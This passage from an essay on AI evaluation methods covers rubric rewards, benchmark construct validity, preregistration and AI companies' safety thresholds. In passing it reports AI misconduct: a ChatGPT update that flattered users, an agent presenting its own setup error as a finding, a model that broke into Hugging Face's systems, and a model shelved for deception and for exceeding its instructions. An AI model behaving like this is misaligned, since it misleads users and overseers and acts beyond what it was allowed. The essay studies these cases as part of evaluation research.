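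The best argument for this approach is that people can recognise quality they couldn't have described in advance. A reader who compares two medical answers will probably notice that one is bloated or subtly wrong, even if no rubric mentions it. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel noticed such faults when it judged answers without criteria. Comparisons also account for trade-offs without anyone having to set weights. A doctor who read the two bicarbonate answers would choose the one with the safe dose, whichever had the higher weighted sum. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' insulin simulation, a language model was also much better at comparing outcomes than at writing a reward function from the same description.

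However, people's choices also reflect much that the developer doesn't want. Gunjal and colleagues point out that rewards learned from comparisons tend to pick up superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' habits, and that they require large numbers of comparisons. For example, a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' ratings flattered users. A written specification can also cover serious situations that are too rare to come up often in comparisons. Outsiders can read it and object to it, which they can't easily do with a preference stored in a model's parameters.

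No experiment described here compares the two approaches directly. Gunjal and colleagues' baselines used a language model's marks rather than a reward learned from human choices. Mahmoud and colleagues used judgements without a rubric only to evaluate the finished model. A model trained to win those judgements might have learned to exploit them too, since optimising a learned preference reward too hard can also make answers worse. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a rubric alone, but they don't show that preferences alone would be better.

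Developers can combine the approaches. Anthropic ranks responses using its constitution, and Gunjal and colleagues' best method gave the grader written criteria but let it make an overall judgement. A team could also train on a rubric and regularly ask people to compare answers without the rubric, keeping those comparisons out of the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, such a check could have shown that the answers were getting worse while the rubric score rose.

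## Defining what an AI evaluation measures before building it

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the rubric score rose while the answers got worse, and a benchmark score can mislead in a similar way. Someone who reads that a model got 95% on a reasoning benchmark wants to know how well it reasons, but the score measures its performance on one set of questions under one scoring rule. Evaluation researchers have borrowed from psychometrics to connect the score to the ability, starting with a written definition of that ability. They have also audited hundreds of benchmarks to see how many include such a definition.

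### From phenomenon to claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain that starts with a phenomenon, the ability or behaviour people want to know about. The designer chooses a task that should reveal the phenomenon and a metric that turns the answers into a score, then uses the score to make a claim about the phenomenon.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. But scores can also depend on things other than reasoning. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either. The problems also require arithmetic. The creators gave their own model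 a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one, so two models' scores can differ because only one was tested with a calculator. Models also do much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they saw some of the originals in training.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths. They are more doubtful that it tests logical reasoning, which is a broader claim than its questions can support.

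### Four levels of measurement

Hanna Wallach and colleagues divide the first part of this chain more finely in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They adapt a framework from political science, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "honesty", including meanings that conflict.
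2. The systematised concept is the explicit definition that the evaluator adopts.
3. The measurement instrument is the set of tasks, instructions and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the numbers that the instrument produces for a particular system.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a word like "reasoning" to collecting questions, without first writing down a systematised concept, which is a written target for the evaluation. As a result, nobody can tell whether a critic of the benchmark objects to the questions or to an unstated definition. A systematised concept lets people argue about the two separately. Cronbach and Meehl wanted definitions in writing for much the same reason.

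### A small evaluation built in four steps

Suppose a company wants to know whether AI agents are honest about their work before it lets one prepare sales reports. (All the details and numbers here are invented.) The background concept, honesty, includes not lying, admitting ignorance, correcting false impressions and expressing the right amount of confidence. The company is mainly worried that an agent will hand over an unfinished report as if it were complete, so it adopts a narrower definition:

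> Candour about unfinished work is the degree to which an agent tells the user which parts of a request it knows it has not completed. It does not include doing the work well, noticing problems or expressing the right amount of confidence.

To build the evaluation, the company writes 40 tasks and plants an obstacle in each. In one task, the agent has to combine 12 monthly sales files, but the April file is damaged. A log records whether the agent saw an error message or other sign of the problem. A grader reads the agent's final message and marks whether the user would learn what is missing. The company also adds 20 tasks with no obstacle, because an agent could otherwise score well by ending every message with "some data may be missing".

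The company tests two agents. Neither gives false warnings on the 20 ordinary tasks, and neither reports an obstacle it hasn't seen. The other measurements follow.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an obstacle | 40 | 40 |
| Agent saw the obstacle | 32 | 40 |
| Agent told the user | 29 | 30 |
| Told the user, as a share of all 40 tasks | 73% | 75% |
| Told the user, as a share of obstacles seen | 91% | 75% |

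The definition covers only problems the agent knows about, so the company should divide by the number of obstacles each agent noticed, which puts Agent A ahead. In eight of its runs, Agent A said nothing about the obstacle because it hadn't noticed it. Without the definition, the company might have divided by 40 and put Agent B slightly ahead.

The company should still report how often each agent noticed the obstacle, since an agent could get a perfect candour score by hardly ever checking its work. A manager who only wants to know how often missing data will go unreported should use the shares of all 40 tasks, in which the agents are almost equal. As with the rescue drug in the diabetes trial, both calculations are correct but measure different things.

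The sample is also small. The 95% confidence intervals for the last row are about 76–97% for Agent A and 60–86% for Agent B, so the company can't be confident that A is more candid. It can claim that Agent A usually disclosed the problems it saw in tasks like these, but not that Agent A is honest in general or that it would admit to breaking a rule, because none of the tasks included a rule it could break.

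### How many benchmarks define what they measure

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks to find out how often designers take these steps. The benchmarks came from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
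| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Most papers gave a definition, but 47.8% of the definitions were of contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness", which researchers define in different ways. Two benchmarks with the same name may therefore measure different things. For contested terms, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the phenomenon excludes, for example "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

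Designers also have to choose questions that represent the phenomenon they defined, and 12.3% of the benchmarks used only questions from easily available datasets. This can narrow what a benchmark tests without anyone noticing. For instance, maths exams for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made from those exams is a poor guide to how a model handles numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

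The review recorded whether each paper stated a definition, but not when the team wrote it. A team could collect questions, test some models and then write a definition to fit the results, and the published paper would usually look the same as if the definition had come first. The 78.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many teams defined the phenomenon first.

Comparing benchmarks with and without definitions in the reviewers' public data would reveal little about the effect of writing a definition. The data contain no independent measure of benchmark quality, only the reviewers' own judgements of whether the task and metric looked like plausible measures of the phenomenon. Careful teams may also be more likely both to write definitions and to build good tests, which would produce a correlation even if the definitions had no effect.

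The item on definitions was also unreliable. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether it explicitly defined the phenomenon. They would have agreed about 66% of the time if each had answered "yes" at random 78% of the time. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, so the gap could be due to chance, but the answers are too inconsistent to divide the benchmarks into two meaningful groups.

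On another item, reviewers judged the claims consistent with the scope of the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, which would leave little for a definition to improve. Designers may be careful about their claims, or their definitions may be broad enough to fit almost any claim.

### Documentation and official guidance

Several groups have tried to get designers to document these decisions. BetterBench, a 2024 project led by Anka Reuel, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for how they were designed, documented and maintained, including whether the designers had defined the ability or concept they were testing. Most of the benchmarks didn't report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and their results were hard to replicate.

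In June 2026, Reuel, Chim and colleagues published a larger successor, *EVALUATION CARDS*, which organises 730 recommendations from 52 papers into a framework for reporting evaluations. The framework's first category, design, covers the goals, the constructs tested, evidence of validity and preregistration of the design. Someone who followed the whole framework would therefore leave a dated record of what they meant to measure and how they planned to measure it.

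Reuel and colleagues also built a public platform that gathers information about evaluations from papers, code repositories and leaderboards. When they used it to audit 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the platform tracks. This figure covers many kinds of documentation, so it doesn't show what share of benchmarks define what they measure. Software that uses a language model extracts much of the information, so a field may be blank because the software missed something the designers wrote.

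The platform leaves out some of the framework, including pilot runs, changes made during a run, and commitments evaluators make beforehand. These often don't appear in published documents, so evaluators would have to enter them by hand, and Reuel and colleagues believe this kind of extra work kept people from adopting earlier reporting forms. They leave these records to separate preregistration systems, which a card can link to. This is a sensible way to get wide coverage, but readers still can't tell whether a definition on a card came before the results unless there is a dated record elsewhere.

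Official guidance recommends a similar order. In the Map stage of the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organisations record a system's intended purpose and setting. In the next stage, Measure, they choose metrics and document any risks they can't or won't measure. NIST's January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations also starts with defining the objective. Neither document tests whether this order makes evaluations more accurate.

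### Testing whether scores reflect the named ability

Designers can use a definition of what an evaluation measures to predict which scores should correlate. Scores on two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is little reason to think that any of them measures mathematical reasoning in particular.

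Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains how to test such predictions with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one AI model's scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, or factors, and e is error, such as confusion over the wording of a particular benchmark. The table L gives the weight of each ability in each score. For two good maths tests and a geography quiz, L might look like this:

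| Benchmark | Weight of mathematical ability | Weight of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Maths test 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Geography quiz | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Researchers can fit this model in two ways. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide in advance which abilities each test depends on, set the other weights to zero and check whether the result fits the data. In an exploratory analysis, a computer estimates all the weights and the researchers name the factors afterwards.

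Kearns describes an earlier study of each type. Ryan Burnell and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of 29 language models and named the three factors they found "language modeling", "reasoning" and "comprehension". David Ilić and Gilles Gignac ran a confirmatory analysis of 591 models, using categories from a theory of human intelligence. The structure they predicted did not fit, so they settled on a statistical model with one factor that affected every test and another that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. They could find out that their categories were wrong because they had written down which tests should go together, whereas Burnell and colleagues had made no such prediction to test.

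A factor that affects every test may partly reflect model size. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores can rise together even if the tests measure different abilities. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after accounting for size. In a standard exploratory analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the sets shared, and larger models tended to score higher on that factor.

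Kearns proposes a different analysis, in which a model's size influences its abilities, and its scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. This analysis produced three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the improvement to separating size from ability, but the S-shaped curve seems to be responsible. An analysis with the curve but without size produced nearly the same factors, which explained 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors in the proposed analysis still rose with size.

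A better account of abilities should also predict results on new tests. Kearns held out one set of questions at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18 sets, and predicted how the top fifth of models would do on the held-out set.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.561 |
| Existing method based on benchmark scores | 1.473 |
| Kearns's method | 1.156 |

The difference between the last two methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). Kearns's method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, but a single set, on working out a sequence of events, accounts for about 70% of the average improvement. So there is no good evidence yet that these factors predict performance better than the existing method. The factors also came from an exploratory analysis, so to find out whether one of them is, say, logical reasoning, someone would have to define logical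 reasoning, predict which new tests should depend on that factor, and check those predictions.

### A tie on an index and a gap at work

Definitions also matter when people combine scores on many benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes such an index, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared these two and four other models on Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard on any task.

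Epoch started by asking whether AI could do its employees' jobs, and that question determined what the scores meant. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that in an earlier round, in October, a score of 65% meant the work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. If an employee had submitted any of the work that scored 65%, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back. On an ordinary benchmark, 65% has no such meaning unless the designer has said what score would be good enough.

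The work tests also cover abilities that are hard to grade automatically. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that only checked whether the code ran would have missed this mistake.

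Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, at 166 to 164, and set a record in maths, but it scored lower in software engineering, at 164 to 167. Someone choosing a model to write software would have done better to compare the software engineering scores than the overall ones.

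Evaluations that define valuable work differently can rank models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wanted to track progress in the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, so they left out industries such as government and real estate. They wrote 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's result, since one model can be better than another at designing chips but worse at planning Epoch's research. Because both groups stated their goals, readers can tell which result is more relevant to a particular use.

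The 17-point gap is also less certain than it looks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks and that each model attempted each task once. Getting full marks instead of zero on two of those tasks would raise a model's average by about 18 points. The leading models from the same two companies had tied at 65% in the October round.

The choice of tasks affects the averages too. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing it makes sense for tracking progress on work that AI can't yet do, but not for estimating how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because removing tasks once models succeed at them makes the average too low.

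## Committing to the plan before results are seen

Epoch explained why it dropped the chart-making task, so readers can allow for the change. An evaluator who dropped tasks after seeing the scores, without telling readers, could raise or lower a model's average. Experimental scientists can also make such choices after seeing their results, and many now limit this by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. Some AI companies make a similar commitment by deciding in advance which test results would delay a release.

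### Registrations, analysis plans and registered reports

Preregistration is meant to prevent p-hacking, where researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant. It is also meant to prevent HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), where they present a pattern they happened to find as one they had predicted. Researchers who preregister can still explore their data, but they have to say which results they planned to look for and which they came across.

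How much a plan restricts researchers depends on its detail and on who checks it. There are roughly four levels:

- **Registry entry.** The researchers record that the study exists and describe it briefly.
- **Analysis plan.** They also state which outcomes they will test, with which statistical method, and which data they will exclude. A good plan defines the estimand too.
- **Reviewed plan.** Someone else checks the plan for gaps before the registry accepts it.
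- **Registered report.** A journal reviews the hypotheses and methods before data collection, and agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

The word "preregistered" can refer to any of these. Psychologists normally expect a preregistration to contain an analysis plan. In economics, the plan is optional in the main registry, and about half of researchers include one.

### How choosing among outcomes produces false positives

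Suppose an AI team changes how it trains a model, and the change makes no difference. The team tests the new model on several benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* benchmarks shows an improvement is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Benchmarks tested | Chance of at least one false improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
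| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

A team that reports only its best benchmark out of five therefore has a 23% chance of announcing an improvement that doesn't exist. Scores on real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the true figure, but the team can also choose among model versions, prompts and scoring rules, which raises it.

These errors add up across a research programme. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, 20 of which help, and a single benchmark detects a real improvement 80% of the time. With one benchmark per change, the team reports about 16 real improvements and 4 false ones. If it runs five benchmarks per change and reports the best result, it reports about 18 false ones. Nearly half of its reported improvements are then false, even if the extra benchmarks let it detect all 20 real ones.

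To prevent this, the team can either name one main benchmark in advance or commit to reporting all five and requiring stronger evidence from each. With a 1% threshold instead of 5%, the chance of at least one false improvement among five benchmarks is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

### Evidence by strength of commitment

A registry entry without a detailed plan seems to achieve little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. The researchers had registered the trial before it ended for 83 of the articles, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan.

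One of the study's methods compares the number of results that barely reach statistical significance with the number that barely miss it. If nobody selects results, the two numbers should be similar. A surplus of barely significant results suggests p-hacking or publication bias, in which significant results are more likely to be published. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but articles with an analysis plan showed less sign of both problems around the usual 5% threshold.

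Unreviewed plans have a weaker record in psychology. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarises several comparisons, most of which found fewer positive results in preregistered studies. The exception was the one that looked only at ordinary preregistration and excluded registered reports. It matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics, and 69% of results were positive in the preregistered group, compared with 68% in the other.

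This doesn't necessarily contradict the economics result. The share of positive results is a less specific measure of p-hacking than a surplus of results just past the significance threshold, because it also depends on how many hypotheses are true and how large the studies are. The preregistered psychology studies had a median of 216 participants, compared with 116 for the others. Larger studies detect more real effects, which could have hidden a benefit of preregistration, but adjusting for sample size didn't reveal one.

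In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. In 2000, researchers began to register that outcome publicly in advance, and 2 of the 25 trials published from then on (8%) found a significant benefit. Other medical comparisons are less clear, and one that Wiseman and Watt cite found no difference between registered and unregistered trials.

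Wiseman and Watt studied parapsychology, the investigation of alleged psychic abilities. The field is a useful test because most scientists doubt that the effects exist, and if they don't, every positive result is an error. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh runs a registry of study plans. Its reviewers have asked for changes to almost every plan, and researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing begins. Of 100 hypotheses registered there, 16% had significant results, compared with 46.6% of 204 unregistered hypotheses in the same journals. Similarly, 33% of the registered experiments supported at least one hypothesis, compared with 63% of the unregistered ones.

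Even 16% is about three times what chance would produce if no psychic effects existed. Some experiments may have had flaws that a plan doesn't remove, such as letting participants pick up the answers through their ordinary senses. Missing studies could also matter, since eight registered studies hadn't yet reported results and researchers had abandoned another five. Watt helped set up the registry, and the comparison was itself exploratory, so an independent replication would be valuable.

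Registered reports are the strongest commitment to a plan. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. For 96% of unbiased tests to succeed, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to show it, so the ordinary articles can't be a fair sample of the tests that psychologists run.

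| Commitment | Studies | Positive with it | Positive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration, usually unreviewed | Psychology | 69% | 68% |
| Public registration of the main outcome | Large heart trials | 8% | 57% |
| Reviewed and permanent plan | Parapsychology | 16% | 46.6% |
| Registered report | Psychology | 44% | 96% |

The rows come from different fields and count results differently, so the sizes of their gaps can't be compared directly. They are consistent with the idea that a commitment works better when someone enforces it. Registered reports, unlike the other forms, also guarantee publication, so part of their gap comes from failed predictions that would otherwise have gone unpublished, not from more honest analysis.

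### Who chooses to preregister

None of these studies assigned researchers at random to preregister, so the groups may have differed from the start. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, and they might have reported fewer false positives anyway. Researchers may also choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis and want to publish whatever the result, which would lower the share of positive results without any change in honesty.

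Brodeur and colleagues looked for one form of self-selection and found no sign that experienced or elite economists were more likely to preregister. However, preregistration rates varied widely between journals and were particularly high in the very top ones. Self-selection is less of a problem for the heart trials because all the later trials were registered, not only those run by researchers who were keen to do so. But medicine also changed over those decades. If ordinary care had improved, for example, a new drug would have had less room to do better.

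Self-selection also matters for policy. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit associated with analysis plans might not last if journals made plans compulsory, which they describe as a variant of Goodhart's law. A voluntary plan may be a sign of care, but a researcher who needs a plan to get published can write one vague enough to permit any analysis.

### Departures from the plan

Researchers often don't follow the plans they publish. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of the 92 (16%) fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered across eight features, including the hypothesis, sample size and rules for excluding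 data.

Clayson doesn't think this shows misconduct. Busy researchers may not bother to report a small change they expect to have no effect, and nobody knows how much most of these changes affect the results. Clayson's study was also a registered report, and it lists its own departures from the plan.

Changing a plan is often sensible, for instance if equipment fails or a planned statistical test turns out to be unsuitable, but readers need to be told. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, only one disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. A reader who trusted the badge would usually have been wrong about what the researchers had committed to.

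Wiseman and Watt cite research finding that in about a third of registered clinical trials, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the registered one. This is the same error as choosing the best of five benchmarks, but anyone can catch it by comparing the paper with the registration.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a prominent paper on good research practice after critics compared it with the project's public records. In the paper, published in 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and replicated them at an unusually high rate, which they credited to large samples, preregistration and open methods. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer found that, contrary to what the team had written, it had preregistered the individual experiments but not the analysis behind the paper's main claim.

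The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the false statement about preregistration and concerns that the team had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing data. The team accepted that the statement was wrong but disputed the other concerns. The retraction shows that a preregistration has to cover the particular claim readers are asked to believe, and that the record is useful only if someone reads it. It doesn't show that the laboratories' methods failed, since the experiments might still replicate well.

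### Honest reports of poor measures

A plan that everyone follows can still lead to the wrong conclusion. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration does little for a weak theory. A precise theory makes clear predictions whether or not anyone registers them, while a researcher with a vague theory can register a prediction that hardly tests it. Registering a measure also does little to help if the measure doesn't capture what the researcher cares about.

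Suppose the developers of the care-management software had preregistered a test of whether it predicted spending as accurately for Black patients as for White patients. They could have followed the plan exactly, reported every result and announced that the software had passed. But they would have had to realise that patients' health was the right thing to compare before they could plan to compare it.

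Defenders of preregistration reply that writing a plan makes researchers think harder about their methods. The 193 pairs of psychology studies provide some support for this. Of the preregistered studies, 55% used a formal calculation to decide how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. But choosing a sample size is much more routine than choosing a good measure, and researchers who like to plan may be more likely to preregister.

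Review before data collection is a more convincing reply, because a reviewer who thinks a questionnaire measures the wrong thing can say so while there is still time to replace it. At an ordinary journal, reviewers raise the same criticism after the researchers have spent their money. How much early review helps depends on what the reviewers look at. Those at the parapsychology registry, for example, concentrate on analysis decisions that could influence the results, such as the rules for excluding data.

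Preregistration also makes a failure harder to explain away. A researcher who has named a measure in advance can't switch to another without leaving a record, so a bad measure may be discovered sooner. But this benefit comes after someone has chosen the measure. Preregistration mainly helps with honest reporting. To choose a good proxy, a designer needs other methods, such as asking what each objective is for or checking the domain knowledge.

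### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers now use language models as participants in psychology experiments to study both people and the models themselves. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that these experiments need preregistration more than most. Experiments with people are expensive to repeat, so researchers are discouraged from trying many versions. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but their questions and scoring rules are usually fixed. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to repeat and leave almost every choice to the researcher, including the model, the prompt, the amount of randomness in the answers and what to do when the model refuses.

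Vaccaro demonstrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to influence a later estimate. For example, a researcher might ask one group whether a river is longer than 2,000 km and another whether it is longer than 6,000 km, then ask both to guess its length. The usual index divides the difference between the groups' estimates by the difference between the anchors. If the estimates were 3,000 km and 5,000 km, the index would be

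(5,000 − 3,000) ÷ (6,000 − 2,000) = 0.5

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A negative index means estimates moved away from the anchor.

Vaccaro measured the index under every combination of six choices:

9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 anchor distances × 3 ways of presenting the anchor × 5 questions × 2 rules for outliers = 2,430 specifications

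The results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could defend the chosen set-up in each case. They could also pick three models that agree and present them as evidence that the effect is general.

Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how models behave. If one model is influenced by anchors and another isn't, both results are correct, but it would be a mistake to describe either as a fact about language models in general. Whether to exclude outliers is different, because that is a choice about how to analyse the answers. The range of results also doesn't show how common each one was. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone to anchoring.

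### A preregistration template for AI

Vaccaro proposes a template that covers these choices. The company that tested two agents for candour about unfinished work could have filled it in like this before running its 60 tasks (the entries are invented):

| Part of the template | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version of each agent, its settings and its time limit |
| Prompts | The full text of every task and instruction |
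| Pilot work | "We tried four versions of the instructions on ten other tasks" |
| Main outcome | Of the obstacles the agent saw, the share it told the user about |
| Grader | The grading model's version and prompt; a person settles unclear cases |
| Excluded runs | Repeat a run if the software crashes; count a refusal as a result |
| Decision rule | Approve an agent only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least 80% |
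| Sharing | Publish the logs of all 120 runs |

Neither agent would pass, since even Agent A's interval has a lower end of about 76%. Without the rule, a manager keen to use Agent A could easily have decided that its score of 91% was good enough. The plan also stops the company from changing which obstacles it counts after seeing the results. But it can't show whether candour about unfinished work was the right thing to test.

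The template allows an experiment to change along the way if the researcher writes down the rule for changing it beforehand. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher switches to a reserve set of harder questions if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%. The researcher can also register a range of models and prompts, with a method for combining the results, which answers the objection that any single set-up is arbitrary.

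John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a pleasing result. But low cost also lets a sceptical reader rerun the experiment with other prompts and models, which is rarely possible with human participants, though Vaccaro expects few reviewers to take the time. Publishing the code doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it lets others repeat the version that worked without revealing the versions that didn't.

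Cheating is a harder problem, because a researcher could run an experiment a hundred times in an afternoon, preregister the version that worked and run it once more. The template includes a history of pilot work and a statement that data collection hasn't begun, but both depend on the researcher's honesty. A secret trial run with human participants costs money and usually leaves records. A preregistration is therefore weaker evidence of a fair test in AI, unless someone else holds the test questions or the logs.

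Vaccaro doesn't test whether the template reduces errors, relying instead on evidence from other fields. Vaccaro cites the study of 193 pairs as a sign that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but that study found no significant difference in either. The evidence for reviewed plans and registered reports is stronger, which suggests that AI conferences would gain more from reviewing plans than from just asking researchers to post them. Some researchers already preregister voluntarily, as Vaid did for the experiments on cheating by AI agents.

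### Thresholds set before testing

AI companies also write down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

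This resembles a preregistered decision rule, but it leaves more to judgement. The levels describe what a model can do, but someone has to decide which tests show that it can, and when a risk is small enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and says it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide. Two honest reviewers could disagree, from the same results, about whether OpenAI had kept its commitment.

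OpenAI has also changed its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Under the 2025 text, it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and might relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system. OpenAI set conditions on relaxing them, including that any adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The earlier rule was easier for outsiders to check because it depended only on whether a model exceeded "medium".

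The Critical level had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that a coming model, Astra, might have reached it for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then changed several of its safety practices and began to rewrite the framework. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

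On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical level. This meant that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

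OpenAI followed its threshold in that it applied a label it had defined more than a year earlier and added safeguards because of it. The threshold didn't prevent the release, but OpenAI hadn't promised in the 2025 text that it would. The company still had to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and it did so while it was rewriting the rules. An outside reviewer could judge the decision more easily if OpenAI had specified beforehand which attacks the safeguards had to stop and how often.

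Similarly, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before applying it to Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model. Anthropic's policy required this standard and other stricter protections because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Narrowing the standard may have been reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic did so because it couldn't meet the original one.

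OpenAI cancelled another release that September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because its researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back.

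This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a planned release, but weaker evidence for setting thresholds in advance. The 2025 framework's capability levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and none limits how often a model may deceive people. The "bar" could have been a written limit or a judgement that Jain's team made after seeing the results. If it was a judgement, it worked well here, but a team could as easily decide to release a model when the company is under more pressure to do so.

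OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power.

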